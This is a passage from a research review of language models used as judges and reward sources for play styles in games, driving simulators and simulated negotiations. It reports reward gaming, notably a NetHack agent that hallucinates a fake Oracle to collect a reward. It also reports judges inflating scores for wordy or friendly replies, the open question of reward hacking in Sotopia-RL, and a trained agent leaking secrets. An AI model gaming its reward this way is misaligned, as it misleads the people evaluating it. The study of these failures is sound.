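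Reasoning lowered giving and cooperation in every pair, but the levels without reasoning matter as much as the drop. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 shared almost equally in the dictator game but defected in 97 of 100 Prisoner's Dilemmas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a little less than DeepSeek-V3 but almost always cooperated, even with reasoning. A model's generosity in one game is therefore a poor guide to how it plays another by default, and a judge model may treat equal splits of money as normal but not cooperation in a matrix game.

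Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps, and its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 percent with one step to 33 percent with fifteen. GPT-4o wrote the list of steps, though, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. Some of the fall may come from such instructions rather than from the extra thinking.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar contrast in a longer public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds and could choose to join a group whose members can punish or reward one another. Out of 20 tokens a round, Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 on average and the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. People contributed 18.3 in the earlier experiment on which the study was based. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting,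 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Since o3-mini cooperated more at higher reasoning settings, the length of the reasoning can't fully explain selfish play.

Even a single model's default depends on how researchers ask. LIRIS found that DeepSeek-R1 rejects any offer below half, whereas in Li and Shirado's experiment it would accept about 22 percent. The newest models in all these studies date from 2025, so the studies don't show how the leading models of late 2026 play. Finding a judge's default would require testing that model with the game and wording it will be given.

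### From player to judge

Recognising a style is a different task from choosing one, so even a reliable measurement of how a model plays would not show how it judges play. A model that always splits equally may still recognise how a stubborn person would play.

The judge model's default way of playing could still affect its judgments. If the description of a style is vague, the judge's threshold for calling a demand greedy might depend on those defaults.

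Some studies change a model's role but keep the game the same. Cook and colleagues had each model either play as Player A in the dictator game or advise Player A, with an otherwise similar description. The table shows the offers estimated by their regressions.

| Model | Offer when advising Player A | Offer when playing as Player A |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% |
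| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% |

Three of these models share equally when the money is theirs and advise another person to keep nearly all of it. Araujo and Uhlig found an even larger change in Llama 3.3 70B. In a game of dividing $10 with another AI, its estimated offer was 92 percent when it played for itself and 20 percent when it advised a person. The generosity of such models seems to depend on their being the player, so it may not carry over to other roles. Phi 4 and OLMo 2 favored even splits both as players and as advisers. An adviser still recommends a choice, however, so its role is somewhere between a player's and a judge's.

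Chan and colleagues found that the larger instruction-tuned GPT-3 models leaned towards cooperation as players. Kwon and colleagues used one such model, text-davinci-002, as their judge, and it labelled stubborn and competitive negotiators almost perfectly. If it also leaned towards cooperation as a player, that did not stop it from recognising uncooperative play. But the two teams used different games, and the prompt for stubbornness contained the rule, so a preference had little room to affect those labels.

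Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, come closer to comparing a model's play with another model's ratings of it. They steered Qwen 2.5-7B with vectors for altruism and forgiveness, built much like Cook and colleagues' control vectors, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate how strongly each response showed the trait. Without steering, Qwen gave away $15 of $100 in the dictator game, so its default was again far from an even split. Moderate steering towards altruism raised this to $55, and the ratings also rose.

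Sun and Zhang steered a model toward forgiveness in a trust game, where it decides how much money to send to a partner who has betrayed it before. With stronger steering, the model wrote more about rebuilding confidence but sent less money, around $30. GPT-4.1-mini rated these responses as more forgiving, so its ratings reflected what the model wrote rather than how much it sent.

Similar steering in a game about making amends tripled the altruism ratings but raised payments by only half. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, because a rating out of 100 need not rise in proportion to dollars.

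GPT-4.1-mini could have made these errors without a default toward fairness, by giving more weight to the explanation than to the amount. This problem can't arise in Kwon and colleagues' coded negotiations, because Alice can't explain herself there. Sun and Zhang also used different models as player and judge, so their results can't show whether a model's verdicts resemble its own choices.

An experiment connecting the two would need the same model to act as both player and judge on the same episodes. None of the studies described here does this. In the ultimatum game, the model would first respond to 50 offers as a player, which would reveal its own threshold. In separate conversations, it would then judge another Responder's answers to the same 50 offers, once for a user who wants at least 60 percent and once for a user who would accept 10 percent or more. The prompts should illustrate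 each style with examples but not state the cut-off.

If the default carries over, the model's errors should fall between its own threshold and the user's. A model that accepts anything above 12 percent would wrongly approve of accepting 40 percent for the first user and make few errors for the second. If the model is only imprecise with numbers, its errors should instead scatter around each user's threshold.

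Comparing models with different thresholds would add evidence, but models also differ in other ways. Mistral 7B has a much higher threshold than GPT-5 mini and is also far weaker, so it might judge badly for reasons unrelated to its threshold. A better test would change the default within one model. An experimenter could apply a control vector for fairness, confirm that the model now plays differently, and have it judge the same episodes again. If its verdicts shifted in the same direction as its play, the two would share a cause inside the model. If only its play changed, a model that plays fairly could still be a neutral judge.

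Sun and Zhang found that strong vectors also make a model less coherent, so the test should include a factual question, such as whether an offer exceeds $4. If answers to that question also get worse, the vector has damaged the model's reading of the episode, and a change in its verdicts would mean little.

The same design would work for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a style such as tit-for-tat appears only over several rounds. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) trained ordinary classifiers on artificial games played by known strategies, with some random mistakes added, and used them to identify the strategies of GPT-4o and other models. The same method could label the model's own games. Such a classifier uses only the sequence of moves, so its labels don't depend on how a language model interprets words like "selfish" or "forgiving".

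## Play styles in NetHack, Hanabi and driving simulators

In the bargaining games, a few lines of code can check whether an agent repeated an offer or finished behind Bob. A style is harder to identify in other games. NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, gives points for collecting gold, killing monsters and reaching deeper levels, so a player who hoards gold and one who seeks fights can finish with the same score. Kwon and colleagues' judge read the whole transcript of a negotiation before answering yes or no, but a NetHack game can last for thousands of turns, too many for a 2023 language model to read as one transcript. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by having the judge compare single lines of text.

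### Three styles in NetHack

NetHack prints a message on 10 to 20 percent of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Klissarov and colleagues collected messages from the games of earlier agents and asked Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, which message in each of 500,000 pairs showed better play. The model could also choose neither. They then trained a small network, the reward model, to give every message a number r that reproduces these preferences through the formula

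P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

A message that scores one point higher than another should win about 73 percent of comparisons between the two. The agent trains on these scores, so it doesn't need to query Llama 2 during the game.

Klissarov and colleagues adjusted the reward in two ways before training the agent. Messages that score below the median get zero reward, and the reward for any other message is divided by the cube of the number of times it has appeared in the current game. The second "You kill the newt!" is worth an eighth of the first, and the third a twenty-seventh. However often the message appears, its total reward never exceeds about 1.2 times the reward for the first, so the agent has to vary what it does to earn more.

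The researchers specified a style by adding two instructions to the judge's prompt, one about what to prefer and one about what never to prefer. The table compares each agent with one trained using the same prompt without those instructions.

| Agent | Prefer | Never prefer | Change on its own measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | collecting gold | fighting, going down | 106% more gold |
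| Descender | going down the dungeon | fighting, collecting gold | 17% more descents |
| Monster Slayer | fighting | collecting gold, going down | 150% more kills |

All three agents did more of what the user asked for. Klissarov and colleagues report each agent only on its own measure, so we don't know whether the agents also did less of what their prompts ruled out. This matters most for the Gold Collector, because new levels contain new gold. The agent could have doubled the gold it collected by searching more thoroughly or by going down the stairs, which its prompt told the judge never to prefer. Knowing how deep the agent went would help to show which it did.

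The adjusted reward also weakens the second instruction. No matter how poorly the judge rates a message, the agent earns zero for it rather than a penalty. A Gold Collector that kills a newt on its way to some coins therefore loses only time. A user who wanted a pacifist would have the same problem, because this reward can encourage other activities but can't punish violence.

The Descender's style hardly conflicts with sensible play. To win, players must retrieve an object from the bottom of the dungeon, and the judge already favoured exploration when the prompt gave no hints about good play. This may be why the Descender improved least. The messages that rose furthest in the ranking under its prompt were about things such as doors, recovered sight and swapping places with a pet. None mentioned stairs, perhaps because "You descend the stairs." already ranked near the top.

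The Monster Slayer is a better test. Every player starts with a pet, usually a kitten or a little dog, and most people wouldn't kill it. With a general prompt about playing well, the judge ranked messages about attacking the pet among the worst. With the Monster Slayer's prompt, "Really attack the little dog?" was among the messages that rose the most, so the reward followed the stated style over the usual reluctance to kill pets.

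We can't tell whether the agent did the same. The message about the dog is the game's request for confirmation, so the agent earns its reward when the question appears, even if it then answers no. Klissarov and colleagues give pet-killing rates only for agents without a special style. Agents trained on the game's own score killed the pet for points 99.4 percent of the time. Training on the judge's general preferences instead, which discouraged killing the pet, lowered the rate to 33.4 percent.

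The messages "You miss the newt." and "The giant rat bites!" also rose under the Monster Slayer's prompt, which asked for agents that "engage in combat". A user who imagined a skilled warrior might be disappointed, but counting a rat bite as combat is a literal reading of her words rather than a shift towards convention.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change how an agent plays in ways nobody requested. In one task, the agent earned an extra reward for finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Agents trained with the usual general prompt learned to eat a hallucinogenic monster and wait until another creature looked like the Oracle, which the game counted as success. Agents trained with a reworded prompt that had nearly the same meaning went down to find the real Oracle. The rewording made no significant difference when the extra reward was the game score.

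### Labelling messages during play

Motif needs a large collection of messages before training starts. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduced ONI, a system that removes this requirement by sending messages to the judge while the agent plays. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, marks each message as helpful or unhelpful.

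The simplest version of ONI stores the labels in a lookup table. Each time a message appears, the agent receives the stored label as its reward, again reduced for repetition. It receives nothing for a message without a label. A wrong label therefore distorts the reward for the rest of training, as a wrong saved verdict did in the ultimatum game.

Zheng and colleagues reused the gold and combat styles but not the Descender. This time they measured both gold and kills for both agents. The gold agent collected more gold and the combat agent made more kills, so ONI reproduced the contrast between the two styles. The results appear only in a plot, and Zheng and colleagues describe the agents relative to each other, which doesn't show whether the gold agent avoided fights or just fought less than an agent that was looking for them.

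A simpler reward failed this test. It represented the goal and each message as sums of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that capture the meanings of words, and rewarded the agent when the two sums were similar. The gold and combat goals produced almost identical agents. Both descriptions mention gold, combat and the dungeon, and they differ mainly in which of these comes after "never". Adding the vectors discards word order, so the reward could not reflect which of these the goal prohibited.

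However, the language model had more help than the simpler reward. Its prompt contained four labelled examples, which Zheng and colleagues relabelled to suit each style. "5 gold pieces." was labelled helpful for the gold agent and unhelpful for the combat agent, while killing a goblin was labelled the opposite way. As in the negotiation prompts, the judge mostly had to apply a rule given in its prompt. Refusing free gold is still odd play in NetHack, and ONI's general prompt labels the same five coins extremely helpful. Despite this conflict, the agents followed the requested styles, at least when compared with each other.

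### Two conventions in Hanabi

*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) introduces instructRL, which uses a language model to suggest actions that fit an instruction. The reward is unchanged, so the agent still trains to score points. Hu and Sadigh tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

In Hanabi, two players work together to build a sequence from 1 to 5 in each of five colours. They see each other's cards but not their own, and they spend a limited supply of tokens on hints about the colour or rank (number) of a partner's cards. Each correctly played card is worth a point, up to 25, and three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. A hint can mean "play this card" or "keep this card". Experienced players often avoid confusion by using colour hints for one meaning and rank hints for the other. It doesn't matter which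 type of hint has which meaning, as long as both players know the convention.

Hu and Sadigh wrote an instruction for each convention. Under the colour instruction, the agent should play any card whose colour its partner has just pointed out, and otherwise it may give a colour hint. They asked GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) whether each possible reply to the partner's last move fitted the instruction. A reply scored 1 if the model assigned "yes" a higher probability than "no", and 0 otherwise.

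These scores define a prior, p, which is a probability for each action before the agent has learned anything about its value. The prior gives approved actions a higher probability. In the version based on Q-learning, the agent estimates Q(a), the points it expects after action a, and chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ log p(a).

With Hu and Sadigh's settings, log p is exactly 1 higher for an approved action than for a rejected one, so approval is worth λ points. They started with λ at 0.15 and halved it repeatedly until it was below 0.01. The instruction can therefore decide between actions of nearly equal value, but it can't make the agent give up a whole card. A second version, based on the PPO algorithm, maximises

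expected score − λ · KL(π, p),

where KL measures how far the agent's policy π departs from the prior.

The instructed agents scored almost as well as the ordinary ones when they played with copies of themselves.

| Average score out of 25 | No instruction | Colour convention | Rank convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 23.96 | 23.78 | 23.92 |
| PPO | 24.25 | 24.25 | 24.10 |

The agents played differently in ways their scores did not reflect. The ordinary Q-learning agent used both kinds of hint to point out playable cards, while the instructed agents relied heavily on the kind named in their instructions.

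People scored higher with an instructed agent only when they knew its instruction. Ten volunteers each played with three agents. They averaged 9.8 points with the ordinary Q-learning agent, 7.8 with an instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen, and 18.7 with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction. They lost one game in ten to wrong plays when they had read the instruction, compared with six in ten when they had not. On average, they rated the statement that the agent's strategy satisfied its instruction 6 out of 7.

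Neither convention conflicts with sensible play, so this experiment could not have revealed a slide. The method would also struggle with a style that loses points. Suppose a Responder in the ultimatum game earns its share of the pot, and the user wants it to reject an offer of 55 percent. Accepting earns 0.55 and rejecting earns 0. With the same kind of prior, λ would have to exceed 0.55 for the agent to reject the offer, whereas the Q-learning agents in Hanabi started with λ at 0.15. The method is designed to favor sensible play in such conflicts unless the user raises λ.

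The same design protects the agent from the language model's mistakes. With a shorter colour instruction, GPT-3.5 gave 113 wrong answers out of a few thousand. The errors were systematic, with 109 of them following a rank hint. Agents trained on these answers still scored 23.75 when paired with agents trained on the correct answers, which scored 23.80 among themselves. This is probably because playing the wrong card costs points, so the agent learned to ignore the wrong answers. An agent rewarded only by the language model would not have had this correction.

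### Aggressive and cautious drivers

In driving simulators, an aggressive style can cause crashes. In *Human-centric Reward Optimization for Reinforcement Learning-based Automated Driving using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained agents to drive on a simulated highway. At each step, a program described the traffic to GPT-3.5, which chose to speed up, slow down, change lanes to the left or right, or do nothing. The agent received a reward of 1 if its action matched GPT-3.5's choice and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues combined this reward with others for safety and efficiency.

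The prompt for the aggressive agent prioritized efficiency, and the one for the conservative agent prioritized safety. A third agent had no stated style. The table also includes an agent trained with the same algorithm but without a language model.

| Agent | Actions that speed up | Actions that change lane | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 83.7% | 2.3% | 0.84 |
| No stated style | 10.3% | 10.3% | 0.80 |
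| Conservative | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.71 |
| No language model | 42.0% | 30.7% | 0.83 |

The agent with no stated style drove much more like the conservative agent than the aggressive one, and sped up far less than the agent without a language model. GPT-3.5's default therefore seems cautious. But every prompt also included general rules for safe driving, so the caution may have come partly from those rules.

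The aggressive prompt overrode those rules on speed. The efficiency reward also favoured driving fast, so it's hard to tell how much of the speed came from GPT-3.5. The conservative agent is clearer evidence that the style affected training, because it almost never sped up, even though this lowered its mean reward. The aggressive agent learned only the part of its style that the prompt spelled out. It changed lanes less often than the agent with no style, though a person who asked for an aggressive driver might also expect some weaving through traffic.

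Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, had Qwen3-14B or Gemma3-12B score the agent's driving from 0 to 10 after each action, and combined this score with the simulator's reward for speed and safety. They prompted the model to prioritise avoiding collisions, driving at about 30 metres per second when safe, and driving smoothly, like a human. The speed score in the table is 0 at 20 metres per second and 1 at 30. The ranges cover three ways of combining the rewards, all after 50,000 training steps.

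| Judge (highway test) | Drives without a collision | Speed score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0.68 |
| Gemma3-12B | 95–99% | 0.22–0.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57–91% | 0.32–0.78 |

Agents trained with Gemma's scores were consistently slow. Across 18 test results, from three road layouts and two lengths of training, their speed score never exceeded 0.48, while agents trained without a judge never scored below 0.64. Agents trained with Qwen's scores were slower than the corresponding agents without a judge in 13 of 18 results, but some drove faster and crashed more.

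Anvar and colleagues attribute part of this variation to how they combined the rewards, but their formulas cast doubt on that. Let e be the simulator's reward and s the judge's score, both between 0 and 1. The "dense" method uses e + s and the "averaged" method uses (e + s)/2. The "centred" method takes e + s − 0.5, which lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and rescales it to between 0 and 1 by adding 0.5 and dividing by 2. The result is (e + s)/2, the same as the averaged method.

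The averaged and centred rewards are therefore identical as described, and the dense reward is twice as large. Yet Qwen's agents avoided collisions in 57 percent of drives with the averaged reward and 80 percent with the centred one. Chance differences between training runs could explain this, as could a detail of the code missing from the formulas. The fast Qwen agents are therefore only weak evidence that Qwen rewards bolder driving. The evidence that Gemma rewards caution is more convincing because all six agents trained with it drove cautiously.

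Slow driving doesn't prove that the judge's scores favoured slowness. Suppose the judge gives every action 7 out of 10, or 0.7 points, regardless of speed, and a crash ends the drive. In a drive of 40 steps, crashing after 10 would forfeit 30 × 0.7 = 21 points of the judge's reward. Scores that don't depend on speed could therefore still make the agent more careful if they are high enough. Training one agent with a constant score would measure this effect.

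Anvar and colleagues don't report how the judges scored fast and slow driving, but they did let both models drive. Gemma never changed lanes, and its speed score was between 0.05 and 0.14 despite the request for 30 metres per second. That suggests a real preference for caution, although the driving prompt put safety first and called slowing down acceptable when unsure. Qwen's results varied too much to show whether caution or the requested speed had more influence.

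### Characters with written personas

*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (Hong, 2026) uses a language model less directly, to train characters for a life-simulation game. The designer describes each character in two or three sentences, and a small Qwen3 model converts the description into a vector. An additional training objective moves a numerical summary of the character's actions closer to the vector for its own persona and further from those of other personas. A handwritten formula separately rewards actions that suit its personality, and no judge reads the character's behaviour.

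To play this game sensibly, every character has to eat, sleep and meet other needs. When Hong removed the additional objective and kept the handwritten reward for personality, the average reward rose from 104.1 to 118.4, but the characters lost their individuality. A program for identifying which of 60 new personas had produced a sequence of actions was right 1.7 percent of the time, no better than chance, compared with 17.0 percent for the full method.

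A character can be recognisable without behaving as its designer intended. For example, a reclusive artist who spent every day jogging would be easy to identify if nobody else jogged. Hong therefore also tested 50 personas based on characters from existing games and on new design briefs. For 22 of them, at least two of the three most frequent actions matched the designer's intent, and for seven, none did. One of the seven was a cranky villager, for whom the handwritten reward outweighed the persona.

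Hong also showed people short lists of a character's actions and asked which of two personality descriptions had produced them. They chose correctly in 68 percent of 900 judgements, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On five of the 30 lists, though, most people chose the wrong one, with fewer than 40 percent of answers correct.

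## Negotiators that speak: when the judge and people disagree

Alice negotiated in coded moves, which could not convey tone. When the negotiator is a language model, the judge has to read the conversation as well as the offers, and the agent can make the conversation read better without changing how it bargains.

Most of the experiments below reward a character for reaching a goal rather than for following a style. They are useful because both people and the judge rated some of the agents, which shows where their ratings disagree.

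### Scores that people did not share

Sotopia is a simulated social world in which two language models play characters with written biographies and private goals. A character can speak, gesture, act or leave. In one training scenario, two friends are on a road trip without food. One wants to keep going, while the other wants to find a town.

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used this world to train Mistral 7B, a small open model. GPT-4 wrote new scenarios and scored each character from 0 to 10 on how fully it achieved its goal. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral to imitate high-scoring conversations. Some agents learned from conversations between two copies of GPT-4, and others from the highest-scoring fifth of Mistral's own conversations. The best agent learned from both, in that order.

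GPT-4 and human raters then scored 28 conversations by each agent, all from hard scenarios with GPT-3.5 as the partner.

| Agent | GPT-4's score | People's score | Difference | People's score for the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 2.98 |
| Trained on its own best conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 4.13 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 4.86 |
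| Trained on both in turn | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 5.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 | 4.08 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 3.64 |

Training raised the score GPT-4 gave the agent by 2.46 points, but raised the score people gave it by only 1.40. The correlation between the two sets of scores fell from 0.76 for the untrained agent to 0.58 for the best trained one.

Besides scoring good conversations more generously than people did, GPT-4 also judged the gaps between agents differently. It scored the best trained agent almost as high as GPT-4's own play, while people rated the agent nearly a point below GPT-4. People rated the agent about the same as GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5 a point and a half below the agent. With so few conversations, though, people's averages are noisy. The trained agent's gain over untrained Mistral narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and its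 shortfall against GPT-4 could easily be due to chance.

Most of the disagreement appeared when Mistral imitated GPT-4. The judge and people differed by only 0.64 on GPT-4 itself, so a general bias toward GPT-4's manner probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Perhaps Mistral picked up GPT-4's way of talking more easily than its skill at achieving its goals, and the judge gave it higher scores for how it talked. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

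The last column shows a drawback for anyone who wants a competitive negotiator. Untrained Mistral scored about the same as its partner, but the best trained agent scored 1.26 points lower than its partner, even though its training data were selected for how well a character reached its own goal. Wang and colleagues interpret the partner's improvement as a sign that the two sides reached agreement more often. People also rated the trained agent 1.91 points higher than the untrained one for its effect on the characters' relationship, on a scale from −5 to 5. Its rating for material gains, on the same scale, rose by only 0.09, though not every scenario involved money.

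Another scenario gives a character the goal of injuring someone he dislikes. In that role, untrained Mistral expressed an intention to go ahead in 100 percent of conversations and the best trained agent in 44 percent, the same as GPT-4. Each figure comes from only nine conversations. Wang and colleagues count the change as a gain in safety, and few people would disagree. It is also a departure from the training objective, since an agent trained to reach its assigned goals became more likely to give up one that most people would condemn.

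### A reward for each utterance

A single score for a whole conversation doesn't show which remarks earned it. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, addressed this by having GPT-4o read each finished conversation and rate how much every utterance had contributed. The reward for utterance t is

r_t = G · A_t,

where G is the goal score for the conversation and A_t is the contribution, from 0 to 1. In a conversation that scored 9, an utterance with a contribution of two thirds earns 6. A separate reward model learned to predict these numbers from the conversation so far, and its predictions trained the agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

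The full method, in which GPT-4o rated each utterance after seeing what came next, reached an average goal score of 7.81 on the hard scenarios. Without that hindsight, the score was 6.69, slightly below that of the model before reinforcement learning.

Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4o score each utterance for relationship (whether it improved the tie between the characters) and knowledge (whether the character learned something new and important). They rescaled all three scores to a 0–1 scale and averaged them. A third of the reward therefore depends on improving the relationship, whatever style a user might want.

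Suppose an agent playing a seller can either hold its price or concede warmly. Holding scores 1 for the goal and 0 for the relationship, while conceding scores 0.6 and 1. Both score 0.5 for knowledge. If the reward is the average of the three scores, holding gets 0.5 and conceding gets 0.7, so the agent learns to concede. It would have learned to hold if only the goal were scored. This would happen even with a perfectly accurate judge, because the designers chose to score the relationship as well as the goal.

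Even the goal score favours pleasant conversation. For this score, GPT-4o has to mark an utterance down if the other character responds negatively or neutrally, and a firm refusal seldom gets a warm response. On the hard scenarios, an agent rewarded only for relationship reached a goal score of 7.24, while an agent rewarded only for the goal reached 7.21. The marking rule may help explain this odd result. Friendliness may be a good way to get what one wants in these scenarios, or GPT-4o may score a friendly conversation as successful when it isn't.

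In one sample conversation, the trained agent plays Naomi, who wants a share of the only blanket on a cold camping night. She acknowledges how good it feels to be warm, promises to stay close to the fire and suggests sharing. Yu and colleagues present this remark as serving all three scores at once. The approach is sensible, but a user who had asked for a stubborn Naomi could reasonably object to it.

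The combined reward also made the agent worse at keeping secrets. Across all 90 scenarios, its average secrecy score was −0.61, compared with −0.09 before reinforcement learning and −0.06 with the goal reward alone. The scale runs from −10 for leaking critical secrets to 0 for leaking none, so the average loss is small, though it would matter more to a negotiator whose secret is the lowest price she will accept.

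### What agreement among judges can show

Yu and colleagues argue that their improvement is not reward hacking. They reason that gains from reward hacking should depend on a particular judge or partner, or disappear when people do the rating. So they tested the finished agents with five judges and five partners, and had people score 28 conversations per agent.

| Who scored the goal | Goal reward only | Relationship and knowledge added | Gain |
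|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.21 | 7.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 7.35 | 8.25 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.49 | 7.35 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.05 | 7.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.49 | 8.05 | 0.56 |
| People | 5.80 | 5.89 | 0.09 |

The two added rewards raised the scores from all five models by more than half a point, but barely raised the scores from people. Some of this gap could be chance, because GPT-4o's averages match those for a larger set of 140 conversations. The agreement among the five judges rules out a quirk of GPT-4o alone, but not an error that all five make.

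The agent was tested with different partners to see whether it had merely learned to exploit the model it trained with. The gains held with these partners too, though GPT-4o did all the scoring. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the partner, the agent scored only 0.17 points more than before reinforcement learning.

Correlation is a poor way to detect this kind of error. GPT-4o's scores correlated more strongly with people's for the agent with the combined reward (0.87) than for the goal-only agent (0.75), yet the gap between GPT-4o's average score and people's was also larger, at 1.92 points compared with 1.41. A judge that added two points to people's score for every conversation would correlate perfectly with them. The extra points would do little harm during training, which compares an agent's possible utterances with one another, but they would mislead anyone who used the scores to choose between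 two finished agents.

The judges might all overrate long replies. The agent's utterances averaged 77 words with the combined reward, 52 with the goal reward alone and 36 under the earlier Sotopia-π method. Yu and colleagues reasonably cite the longer utterances as evidence that the agent hadn't collapsed into short stock replies, but the extra length could also have raised the judges' scores.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared the ratings of three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with those of 151 people who rated a subset of the same responses. The judges' ratings of how verbose each model was correlated with its word count at 0.87, while people's ratings correlated at 0.44.

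Noise in people's ratings could account for much of what looks like a bias that only the judges have. Contreras estimates the reliability of people's verbosity ratings at 0.31, which limits their correlation with anything else to about √0.31 = 0.56. Dividing people's correlation of 0.44 by this limit gives 0.79, not far below the judges' 0.87. The ratings also measured only wordiness, so they don't show that judges give wordy agents higher goal scores.

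Another result is less vulnerable to this objection. Contreras also had the models describe themselves in a questionnaire. On responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts and engages, the self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's (0.26 after correction for noise). The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after Contreras controlled for length and formatting. Language models may therefore share an idea of a good assistant that affects both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive rather than established because the comparison included only 25 models.

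Judges may share such an idea, so the 0.09 in the table's last row is better evidence about Sotopia-RL's added rewards than the five figures above it, even though it comes from fewer conversations.

### Keeping to a persona

Rewarding a model for staying in character is closer to rewarding a style. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to play patients, students and chat partners. Without this training, models tend to abandon these roles. A model playing a depressed patient, for example, may become cheerful after a few turns with a therapist. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that this comes partly from earlier training to be helpful and harmless, which often makes models overly cheerful.

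They used a larger Llama model as the judge and measured consistency in three ways:

- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of a character's lines that fit the persona.
- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of lines, after the first, that contradict no earlier line.
- **Q&A consistency** uses questions about the persona, such as whether the patient likes crowds. After each turn the judge answers them from the conversation, and the score is the share of answers that match the persona.

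For a persona P and lines r_1 to r_T, the first measure is

C = (1/T) · Σ J(P, r_t),

where J is 1 if the judge finds the line consistent and 0 if not. Only this measure served as the reward.

The consistency score rose by 58.5 percent for chat partners, 37.6 percent for patients and 20.6 percent for students. These must be relative gains, because the untrained model scored 0.62 as a chat partner in an earlier test and the maximum is 1. A 58.5 percent gain from 0.62 would bring the score to about 0.98. In summary, Abdulhai and colleagues report that training reduced inconsistency by over 55 percent.

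The most telling case is the patients, who stayed closer to their conditions after training. A judge that favored pleasant conversation should have rewarded a quick recovery instead. The reward evidently moved the model towards the stated character and away from its cheerful default.

The judge also agreed with people more often than people agreed with one another. In the paper's tables, the judge agreed with people 80 percent of the time on average, and people agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. The paper's text gives these averages as 77 and 69 percent. Errors by individual raters could explain the gap. If two raters are each right 80 percent of the time, independently, they agree with each other on 68 percent of cases, while a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 80 percent. Agreement varied by measure, from 88 percent for whether a patient's lines fitted the persona to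 50 percent for Q&A consistency in casual chat, which is about the level expected by chance.

These comparisons checked the judge, but Sotopia-π suggests that a judge can become less reliable after an agent has trained on its scores. People's ratings supported the improvement in consistency, but they covered only ten conversations per trained model. A patient could also get a perfect score by mentioning his insomnia in every line. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may penalise a character who changes for a good reason.

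### When agreement is the aim

A character that abandons its opposed position has not always failed. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find plans that both sides of a dispute can accept. Two copies of the model receive a dilemma and opposed personas, such as one that wants to minimise cost and one that wants to maximise quality, and have seven turns to agree. GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have agreed and scores the final plan from 0 to 5 against an ideal called Collective Agency, which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. The reward is 0 if they do not agree.

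During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91 to 97 percent, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. These changes show that the training worked as its designers intended. If a user had asked for two stubborn negotiators, the same changes would suggest that the agents were drifting away from the requested style.

A model trained on the same ideal without negotiation tended to produce high-minded but impractical proposals, so GPT-5.2 preferred its resolutions to the untrained model's in only about 40 percent of decided comparisons. The model trained through negotiation won about 60 percent. In one dilemma, a therapist learns that a client committed a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona defends confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed guiding the client towards a voluntary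 confession, which gives each side something.

The reward still doesn't measure whether each side got anything. The prompt instructs both copies to stay true to their personas, but the judge scores the plan only against the dilemma and the shared ideal, so a persona that gives in at once can get the same reward as one that argues before reaching the same plan. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that faster convergence may mean premature compromise, and suggest measuring how well the final plan serves both agents' objectives.

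### Sounding stubborn and bargaining stubbornly

A seller might call $50 her final offer, then $45, then $40, while another thanks the buyer warmly at every turn but never moves from $50. Under Kwon and colleagues' rule, only the second seller is stubborn, but a judge that reads free conversation might well label the first one stubborn instead.

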